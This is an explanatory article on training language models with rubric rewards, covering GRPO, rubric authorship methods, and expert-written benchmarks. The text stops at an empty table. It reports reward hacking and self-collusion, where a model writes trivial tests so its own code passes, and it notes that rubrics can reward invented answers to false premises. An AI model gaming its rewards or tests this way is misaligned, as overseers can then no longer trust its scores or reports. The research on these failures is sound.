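# Task-specific rubrics written by separate models or experts as reinforcement-learning rewards

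## Why open-ended tasks need written criteria, and who writes them

Reinforcement learning with rubrics trains large language models on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as advising a patient or writing a research report. For each training question, a person or a separate language model writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Another model checks answers against the list, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that the word *rubric* comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. The method grew out of an older one that uses exact checks as rewards and works well in mathematics and programming.

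### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving a probability to each possible next token. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by scoring the model's answers. The trainer samples several answers to the same question or instruction, the *prompt*, from the model in training, the *policy*. Something outside the policy gives each answer a number, the *reward*. The trainer then updates the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. People cannot score that many answers quickly enough, so the reward has to come from a program or another model.

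The usual rule for turning rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier method needed a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to have done. GRPO drops that network and compares the answers with each other. If a group of answers to one prompt earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

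$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, while a clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep each step small.

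Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. A criterion that all four answers meet, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every reward and drops out of the calculation. Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes the size of the differences, so a group that splits evenly between 0.70 and 0.72 produces the same advantages as one that splits evenly between 0.10 and 0.90. A judge's small inconsistencies can therefore change the policy as much as a real gap in quality. Researchers dispute this division for other reasons too, and one variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out.

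When a checker can only mark answers right or wrong, the model learns nothing from many of the groups of answers it samples. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of a GRPO update on a prompt marked this way is proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when the marks split evenly and zero when they are all the same. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be unanimous. A rubric can break some of these ties, because two answers that both fall short may still meet different numbers of criteria.

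### What an exact check, a preference model and an overall mark miss

In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert and colleagues named training with exact checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A function compares the answer with the known solution and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. DeepSeek used the same idea to train R1-Zero, with rules that compared final answers to mathematics problems with the true ones and a compiler that ran programs against prepared tests. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It remained weak at writing and open-domain questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of the training.

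Exact checks can fail even on tasks with verifiable answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls because the checker accepts some wrong answers. Open-ended tasks pose a larger problem because they often have nothing exact to check. Even where verifiable rewards do apply, they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field.

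A medical question shows the limits of checking answers with a program. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the body. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the *reference answer*, a trusted answer that the policy does not see, recommends about 150 mEq because rapid full correction can cause complications. A program that checks for the number 150 would give a bare "150 mEq" the same reward as an answer that explains the danger, and would give no reward to a well-reasoned plan that starts at 130. Research reports are even harder to check this way. A program can count words or look for a required heading, but it cannot determine whether the report addresses the question.

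A *preference model* can score an answer without a known solution. Developers train it on pairs of answers labeled with the better one, and it then gives any new answer a single number. DeepSeek used such models for general prompts. It trained one on 66,000 pairs in which the winning and losing answers had similar lengths, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer long ones. In the second of R1's two reinforcement-learning stages, the company used this reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that using it for longer could lead to *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its score without improving its answers. It chose not to use learned reward models for mathematics and code. Gunjal and colleagues list length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the surface features that preference models pick up, and a long research report gives all of these many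 chances to affect the score. The score also doesn't show whether the bicarbonate dose had any effect on it.

One could instead prompt a strong language model to score each answer from 1 to 10. This needs no training data, but the model must decide what matters each time. It may score a research report mainly on breadth one time and on sourcing the next. Viswanathan and colleagues argue in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) that having to choose the criteria makes judging harder and so weakens the signal, since reinforcement learning depends on judging an answer being easier than producing it.

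A rubric settles what matters beforehand. For the acidosis question, Gunjal and colleagues give seven criteria, paraphrased in this table:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq before adjusting the dose | 3 |
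| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
| Gives only the full calculated dose and does not mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 |

The last line is a *negative criterion*, which lowers the score of an answer that fits it. The bare "150 mEq" now earns 5 of a possible 22 points, and the explained answer earns most of them. But the list can still rank answers badly. An answer that works through the formula with the patient's values and stops at 780 mEq, with no warning, gains at least 8 points (5 + 3) and loses 1, so it outscores the bare safe dose. Someone has to choose the criteria and weights well, and much of the research on rubrics is about how to do that.

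An exact check is the simplest rubric, with one criterion that a program decides, so Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a generalisation of verifiable rewards. They also tested, separately from training, whether rubrics help a model judge answers. They took clinicians' approved answers to medical prompts, made worse versions through controlled edits, and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. Judges of every size did better with a rubric than without one, and the smallest gained most. Spotting a deliberately damaged answer is probably easier than ranking sixteen answers from the same policy, so the result supports the idea of written criteria more than it shows how much they help in training.

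### Author, judge and policy

Training with rubrics involves three roles. The *author*, a model or a person, writes the criteria, the *judge* decides whether an answer meets them, and the *policy* produces the answers and learns from the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* used OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o as authors, the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, as the policy. Viswanathan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both author and judge, and trained 7-billion-parameter models from the same family. The author and policy can therefore be related even when they are separate models, and models of one family may well share blind spots.

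The policy should not write its own criteria if training rewards it for the resulting score, because it could then raise its reward either by giving better answers or by writing easier criteria. The reward does not distinguish between the two, and writing easier criteria takes less skill.

The clearest evidence comes from programming, where a model can write the tests that its own code must pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, call the resulting failure self-collusion. A model that can read its code while writing the tests produces trivial ones, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty for weak tests. Earlier systems guarded against this by hiding the code from the test-writing step, but the tests were then generic and missed bugs specific to the code. Wang and colleagues split the work between two models, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for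 exposing defects, so the tester can safely read the code.

Using separate coder and tester models brought modest gains. With models of 1.5 billion parameters, the pair averaged 56.95% on three coding benchmarks, against 55.88% for a single model in both roles and 56.23% for training on human-written tests. At 7 billion parameters, the pair led the single model by only a third of a point. Because the single model already wrote its tests without seeing the code, the comparison doesn't measure how much harm open collusion would do. Separation makes it possible to let the tester read the code. When Wang and colleagues stopped the smaller tester from doing so, the coder's score on one benchmark fell from 72.69% to 68.66%.

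Separating the tester from the coder did not by itself produce demanding tests. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the tester for valid tests but not for difficult ones, it drifted to trivial tests, even though it was not rewarded for the coder's success. They also ran every proposed test against a known correct solution and corrected or discarded the faulty ones, but no program can check a rubric criterion such as "explains why the first correction is only partial" in this way.

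Some developers use a weaker separation. *ReqEvolve* (2026), a system that modifies software to meet users' requests, uses the same model to write tests and code, and its developers name collusion as a risk. Their precautions include different instructions for each role and a fresh call to the model each time, so that no context carries over. This may be enough when the model is not trained on the outcome. The concern that a model will write easy criteria for itself applies fully only when training rewards it for writing the criteria as well as for answering. A policy that wrote rubrics without being rewarded for it would gain nothing from making them easy, but its rubric and its answer would both omit whatever it did not know about acidosis.

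### From fixed principles to a rubric for every prompt

The first written criteria used to train language models were general principles. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two answers. An independent model compared each pair using one principle drawn at random, and its choices became training data for a preference model. Drawing from several principles made the preference model more robust than using the same one throughout. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Because the principles had to apply to any prompt, none could mention a detail specific to one prompt, such as a bicarbonate dose. They also influenced the policy only through the single score that the preference model gave each answer.

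Criteria for individual prompts were first used in evaluation. Cook and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to turn a user's instruction into a checklist, a rubric of yes/no questions, and used such checklists to assess answers. HealthBench (2025) tests medical conversation using criteria that 262 physicians wrote and a language model applies. Both showed that a judge could assess answers using criteria written for a single prompt, but according to Han and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues, neither used the criteria as a reward in reinforcement learning.

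Two papers from July 2025 took that step. *Rubrics as Rewards* (RaR), from the data company Scale AI, used rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers for about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which used checklists that a model derived from 130,000 instructions in real users' conversations.

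RaR and RLCF use the scores differently. In RaR, the judge scored sixteen answers from the current policy for each prompt, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. In RLCF, Viswanathan and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt before training began, scored both, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion. They then trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair with direct preference optimisation, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. An RLCF checklist is therefore only used to compare two existing answers, while a RaR rubric has to remain reliable as training changes the policy's answers, including in ways the rubric's author did not foresee.

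## How a model writes a rubric for each prompt

To get a rubric, a developer sends a strong language model the prompt and instructions for writing criteria, and the model returns a list of criteria, usually with weights. The instructions are similar across systems, but the other material given to the model varies more. It may be nothing, a trusted reference answer, a few flawed answers, several good ones or an entire scientific paper. A model given only the acidosis question has to rely on its training for the safe dose. If it is also given the reference answer, it can copy the dose into a criterion, along with any mistake the answer contains.

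### The prompt alone

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from rubrics that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone. They ask for yes/no criteria that each test one thing, so a criterion about who the first US president was and how many terms he served must be split in two. Each criterion must also contain the information the judge needs to apply it, so "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" is acceptable but "mentions the capital city of Canada" is not. No two criteria may penalise the same error. GPT-4.1 weights each criterion from 1 to 3, with 3 for anything whose absence would frustrate the user or make the answer completely wrong.

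Putting the answer in the criterion makes judging easier but makes the rubric harder to write. If the model writing the rubric gets a fact wrong, the judge will mark down correct answers every time. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write only criteria it is confident about. This should prevent some of these errors, but it probably also removes difficult points on which good answers differ.

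They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an answer should fail about half the criteria. This suits GRPO, where a criterion that every answer meets cancels out. But a rubric writer that has seen no answers can only guess which criteria will be hard to meet.

A model can write a rubric from the prompt alone when the prompt states its requirements. One user in the RLCF data asked for a sentence with the word "dense". The checklist covers whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence, and there is little else to check. The acidosis question, by contrast, is about an amount and doesn't indicate that a good answer explains the danger of correcting too fast. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* calls writing the checklist from the prompt alone *direct* extraction and warns that the result may just repeat the instruction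 in pieces.

### A reference answer

RaR gives the author a reference answer as a stand-in for expert knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric:

- It should draw on expert guidance, so that it captures the facts and reasoning steps a correct answer needs.
- It should cover several sides of quality, including accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and should name common errors.
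- It should mark some criteria as more important than others.
- Each criterion should make sense by itself, so that a judge without specialist knowledge can apply it.

The rubric writer then produces 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description, a label and a weight. *Essential* criteria are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. *Important* criteria cover key reasoning, and *optional* ones cover style or extra depth. *Pitfall* criteria are negative and carry a weight of −1 or −2. For multiple-choice questions, the writer includes an essential criterion such as "Identifies (B)", so the rubric contains an exact check. The writer uses the reference answer only for guidance and may add points that it lacks.

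Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for 20,166 medical prompts and o3-mini to write rubrics for 20,625 science prompts. Half of the medical prompts concern diagnosis, and the science prompts range from organic chemistry to astrophysics. Both sets average about 7.5 criteria per prompt, close to the minimum of seven, so the models seldom wrote much longer lists. Important and essential criteria make up nearly two thirds of each set. Each rubric has one pitfall criterion on average.

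The science set includes a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. It asks for an explanation that uses the principle that like dissolves like and the role of *Ksp* values, which describe how far ionic solids dissolve. It also asks how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. No such word exists, and the question probably meant emulsifiers, substances that keep liquids such as oil and water mixed. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol. From these, the author wrote the following rubric, shortened here:

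| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene | Essential | 5 |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 5 |
| Discusses Ksp, although boric acid is covalent and not ionic | Important | 4 |
| Explains, with an example, how immulcifiers could change solubility | Important | 4 |
| Uses the chemical properties of the acid and solvents to justify the difference | Important | 4 |
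| Gives further examples or detail on how solvents act | Optional | 2 |
| Must not assume that Ksp values for ionic compounds settle the solubility of a covalent acid | Pitfall | −1 |

The rubric writer copied the garbled word into a criterion worth 4 of the 24 available points. A policy would probably lose those points by saying it doesn't know the word, and could earn them by inventing an explanation of immulcifiers. Training on many such prompts would reward going along with false premises.

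Ksp is a poor tool for a covalent acid, and two of the criteria account for that fault in the question. But the model that wrote the rubric also repeated a meaningless word from the same question. The reference answer could not have helped with the word, because it supports only the first criterion. The other six come from the prompt and the model's own knowledge. The bicarbonate rubric has a much fuller reference answer, and nearly every criterion restates part of it. How much a reference answer grounds a rubric therefore depends on how much the answer contains.

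Pitfalls are also worded inconsistently. The bicarbonate pitfall describes a fault, so an answer that meets it is bad, whereas the boric acid pitfall describes the absence of a fault, so an answer that meets it is good. Both have a weight of −1. The instructions to the author call for the first form, but Gunjal and colleagues say their pitfalls use the second. A judge has to work out from the wording of each pitfall whether a "yes" counts for or against the answer.

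When they removed the pitfalls from a set of rubrics written with reference answers, the trained policy still scored 37.2%. They suggest that a model finds it hard to foresee the mistakes answers will contain. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

### Flawed answers

The RLCF method avoids some of this guesswork by showing real mistakes to the model that writes the rubric. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, first answer the instruction, so the answers vary in quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then uses these answers to list all the ways an answer could fail. It turns the list into a checklist of yes/no questions and gives each one an importance from 0 to 100. An answer is acceptable only if every question gets a "yes". Viswanathan and colleagues call this way of writing checklists *candidate-based* generation.

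For criteria that a program can decide exactly, such as whether a text contains any Arabic, a model also writes a short Python function. The instructions discourage it from trying this often. According to them, a reliable and cheap human expert will handle whatever it leaves, and deferring to this expert is the safest choice 95% of the time. In fact, a language model does the other checks.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared candidate-based checklists with direct ones on InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions with detailed requirements. They graded the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o graded them for all 500 without knowing which method had produced which list. The figures are percentages:

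| Quality | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| One aspect per item | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

Both graders preferred the candidate-based lists overall, but they disagreed on comprehensiveness. On that measure, the candidate-based lists were 8 points ahead in the hand grading and 4.4 points behind in GPT-4o's grading. Viswanathan and colleagues nonetheless write that the two evaluations agree.

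Both figures are open to doubt. The hand grading covered only 50 instructions, so if each list received one verdict, the 8-point gap is a difference of four lists. The people grading had also invented the method. GPT-4o graded ten times as many instructions, including the harder ones, but it found almost no items that combined several aspects, while the hand grading found them in about a third of the direct lists. If GPT-4o missed those items, it may also have missed what the lists left out.

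GPT-4o's judgment could still be right, because a model that writes a rubric from observed failures may omit a requirement that every sample answer happened to meet. The omission would do little harm at first, but if training later led the policy to stop meeting that requirement, the rubric would not lower its score.

Similarly, in early RLCF experiments, the policy sometimes produced a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, and the checklists didn't penalise this. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one universal requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the answer addresses the request directly without off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context. Combining these two questions breaks their own rule of one aspect per item. The original omission also shows that a checklist writer thinking about one instruction can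 easily leave out what every answer needs.

Policies trained on candidate-based checklists beat those trained on direct ones on two of three instruction-following benchmarks and tied on the third.

### Strong answers compared with each other

Weak answers help a rubric's author write criteria that catch obvious failures. As the policy improves, though, fewer of its answers fail obviously, and many may earn the same score. In a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric has to be accurate mainly when comparing the best answers.

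Their argument begins with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible trained policy is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation.

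Now suppose each answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the starting policy's answers. A function $f$ turns true quality into the reward that training uses. It may put answers in the wrong order, but the rewards must also spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained policy then moves the same distance from the starting policy whatever $f$ is, and that its average true quality is a weighted average over the reward scale:

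$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is its weight. The weight grows exponentially with the reward, so errors near the top of the scale matter far more than errors near the bottom.

For example, if the starting policy's average quality is 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a trained policy with an average of 0.90 under a perfect reward. If the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the average is still 0.90 to two decimal places. If it ranks the better half in reverse order, the average falls to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues make similar calculations and find that a reward that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best result at moderate amounts of optimisation. Errors in ranking the best answers do little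 damage early in training and a great deal later, which is the usual course of reward hacking.

The argument makes the strong assumption that reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so two equally good answers always receive the same reward. Real judges can violate this assumption, for example by crediting a poor answer that happens to contain the right phrases. The formula does cover the case where poor answers receive top rewards, and the damage there is severe, but a rubric's author cannot prevent it just by learning to tell excellent answers from good ones. The proof also assumes a smooth spread of rewards, while a rubric of seven criteria produces many ties.

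The policy seldom produces excellent answers before training, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. A preference model trained on such answers can learn their style rather than their substance, and adding 5,000 of them to one preference model's training data did not help it guide the policy. Zhang and colleagues expect a rubric to have less of this problem, since it scores only what its criteria mention.

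Their procedure, *refinement through differentiation*, starts with a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone. A judge scores a pool of strong answers against it. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring answers, with the current rubric in view, and turns their differences into new or revised criteria. The cycle repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must mention urgent imaging, such as a contrast-enhanced CT scan, to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

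Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics made in five ways. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for "good" answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro for "great" ones, and 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of strong models for a "diverse" pool. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a stronger relative of the starting model. The last two give the percentage of answer pairs for which the rubric and GPT-4.1 favored the same answer, first for pairs from Qwen3-8B and then for pairs from the weaker base model.

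| What the author compared | Wins, general | Wins, health | Wins, finance | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompt only) | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

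Comparing great answers helped, and repeating the comparison helped more. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Diversity added 3 points in health but 1 point or less in the other two columns, and it slightly lowered agreement on the stronger answers, where the theory predicts the benefit. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the stronger pairs, although Zhang and colleagues counted every tie as a disagreement, which lowers these figures.

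Training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave win rates of 35.9%, 25.8% and 26.0%. In the general and health domains, this worked better than training with rubrics written from the prompt alone, and only training with the refined rubrics did better.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks to test how well each procedure captures a fixed set of preferences, so the win rates are weak evidence of whether those preferences are good. Two benchmarks with criteria from human experts offer a partial check, though a language model still applied the criteria. The score rose from 0.300 with prompt-only rubrics to 0.351 with fully refined ones on HealthBench, and from 0.269 to 0.302 on the finance part of PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work.

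Longer runs in health and finance followed the pattern the theory predicts. With prompt-only rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With rubrics refined on several diverse pairs, they held up much longer but still declined late in training, so refinement delayed reward hacking without preventing it.

To see what refinement changed, Zhang and colleagues had a language model sort the revisions into types. Revisions prompted by good answers more often fixed errors, removed redundant criteria and added penalties for mistakes, while those prompted by great answers more often split complex criteria into parts and demanded stronger evidence. Most of these differences were modest. Of the revisions that split a criterion, for example, 55.9% came from great answers and 44.1% from good ones.

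All of these comparisons take place before training and use other models' answers. Some later methods use the policy's answers to rewrite the rubric during training.

### A scientific paper

Sample answers are no use as a guide for writing a rubric when even strong models answer badly, as may be the case in research planning. A plan for a new experiment has no reference answer, and running the experiment to test the plan is slow and expensive. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) bases its rubrics on published papers, whose researchers have already worked out what a sound plan needs.

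Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three ideas in it that are new to it. For each idea, it writes a research goal that describes the researchers' situation and constraints without giving away the solution. It then drafts 15 criteria, with access to the whole paper, and writes a reference solution. Goel and colleagues instruct it to limit the criteria to features that a valid plan must have, and to leave out trivial details and numerical results that nobody could predict beforehand.

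A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, keeps the ten best and most varied criteria. It also scores each paper's three sets of goal, rubric and reference solution, and keeps the best set. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers, 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and a further set from medicine. Filtering made little difference in a test with a smaller policy, which met 29.7% of criteria with filtering and 28.8% without it.

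One goal from the machine-learning set is to develop a framework that automatically improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. The first five criteria in its rubric restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation and the ability to handle many tools. The other five cover points the goal does not mention. Two of these are that the framework should use trial and error to imitate how people learn to use tools, and that it should decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation.

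These unstated criteria are the main benefit of showing the rubric writer a paper, since a writer given only the goal might not think of them. They can also reward a policy for rediscovering the published solution. Stopping at the right time seems necessary for any such framework, but learning by trial and error looks more like this paper's particular method. A plan that reached the goal by another sound route would lose the point for trial and error.

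Goel and colleagues asked machine-learning experts to rate the criteria. The experts judged 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan, which leaves between one and two doubtful criteria in an average rubric of ten. The rated criteria were for goals from the roughly 2% of papers that leading conferences had singled out, while the training goals came from all accepted papers, so the training rubrics may be somewhat worse. The ratings cover only the criteria the model wrote, so they don't measure how many necessary features it missed.

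The reference solutions were much weaker than the rubrics. By Claude-4-Sonnet's grading, they met only 24.1% of the criteria, even though Llama-4-Maverick had both the paper and the criteria when it wrote them. Goel and colleagues attribute this to vague summaries that left out important details. A model can apparently identify what a good plan needs from a paper without being able to write the plan, so a less capable model is better used to write rubrics than reference solutions.

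As in RLCF, Goel and colleagues add general requirements to the rubric for each prompt. They use the same seven guidelines for every goal, based partly on known weaknesses of research ideas written by models. The guidelines cover issues such as overlooked flaws, cost, ethics and consistency with the rest of the plan. The judge credits a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of these guidelines.

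### Preference data, and authors trained on it

Calling a strong commercial model for every new prompt is expensive, so Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, use one to write a collection of rubrics and then train a smaller model to write them instead. The collection covers 35,700 instructions from six public datasets spanning general conversation, instruction following, science and medicine.

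GPT-4.1-mini writes each rubric from the prompt and two or more answers ranked by preference. It first lists *hard rules*, which are requirements stated in the prompt. It then notes why the preferred answer is better and turns each reason into a general *principle*. For example, one prompt asks for the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" in negative form. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The hard rule is to rewrite the sentence in negative form. The principles are to preserve the original meaning while negating it and to keep the sentence's grammatical structure.

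Liu and colleagues forbid the rubric's author to mention concrete facts, names or topics in the principles, and their instructions treat any criterion that does so as invalid. This is nearly the opposite of what Gunjal and Zhang and their colleagues ask for. Under the OpenRubrics rules, "recommends about 150 mEq" could not be a criterion. The nearest principle might be that the answer should recommend a safe dose, and the judge would have to know which dose is safe. A general principle is less likely to spread an author's factual mistake and is easier for a small model to learn to write, but in medicine it leaves the judge to supply the clinical facts, which is the hard part.

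A filter then removes rubrics that lead to the wrong choice. A judge model compares two answers using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues keep the rubric for that pair only if the judge picks the answer that the data marks as better. If a prompt has more than two answers, the judge must also choose correctly on at least half of all the pairs when using the rubric. A useless rubric can still pass if the judge would have chosen correctly without it.

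The filter also relies on the preference labels. For the medical and science prompts, small open models wrote the answers, and two existing preference models, rather than people, ranked them. The rubrics can therefore inherit biases that they were meant to avoid, such as favoring longer answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the underlying models and data may carry over.

Finally, they trained Qwen3-8B on the surviving rubrics to write criteria from the prompt alone, as GPT-4.1 does in Zhang and colleagues' first step, and trained a second copy as the judge. On benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the pair averaged 70.1%, against 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that did both jobs. Because both copies were trained, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better criteria. The model that writes the criteria learned about good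 and bad answers from the contrasts in its training data.

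## Human and model authors compared on quality and cost

Specialists can also write rubrics, and theirs are the natural standard for judging rubrics written by models. Most public evidence on what it takes for specialists to write them comes from benchmarks, which cover a few thousand prompts at most.

### How experts produce a rubric

HealthBench is the largest of these benchmarks. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and that its 262 physicians worked across 60 countries. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation.

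PRBench covers finance and law, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. The legal experts all held a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years' experience. Each expert wrote a question of the kind that they or their clients would ask, and then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. For every criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level's range. Akyürek and colleagues chose this order to make the weights, which run from −10 to 10, less noisy.

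A second expert then edited the rubric and sent comments back to the first. An automated check enforced rules similar to those that developers give to models, such as testing one aspect per criterion. An expert who had not written the task then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, an average PRBench rubric, with between 17 and 18 criteria, contains about one that another specialist would reject. This review covered only the criteria on the list, so it can't reveal any that the first two experts left out.

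Even after this process, some criteria break the rules. One sample task is to explain how a bank can keep its liquidity above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. A criterion worth 10 points requires the answer to state all four steps that should follow an early warning, so an answer with three of them scores the same on it as an answer with none.

Experts can approve a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. When two experts graded the same answers on 101 PRBench tasks, their agreement averaged 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

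*ProfBench* is much smaller than PRBench and took more work per task. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 specialists to write its 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each task calls for a report of several pages, and its rubric has 31 criteria on average. The specialists had to justify every criterion in writing and could not use a language model at any stage. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. When two further specialists regraded a sample of answers, agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912. The extra reviewing may explain part of the difference in agreement between the two benchmarks, though their tasks and statistics also differ.

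Wang and colleagues wanted human-written criteria partly because of a problem they saw in DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark for research reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the benchmark's criteria and reference answers, and then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of the four measures, by far the best result. They attribute the high scores to Gemini's role in creating the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro may simply have written good reports, but a model's criteria are likely to favor the answer that model would have given. In training, such criteria would push the policy toward the habits of the model that wrote them.

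Human authors also sometimes write unnecessary criteria. One ProfBench task asks for an investment memo on bonds that pay for vaccination campaigns. Its rubric checks whether the memo states that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments in the world, though a good memo could easily leave that out.

Benchmarks use rubrics only for testing, but Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had people write them for training as well. Their general set uses real users' questions, and their expert set covers physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. They hold back another 819 prompts for evaluation. Their annotators followed nearly the same rules as PRBench's. Rezaei and colleagues observe that rubrics fixed before training, whoever writes them, tend to cover what a good answer contains more than what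 it should avoid.

The table compares the size of these human-written sets:

| Set | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
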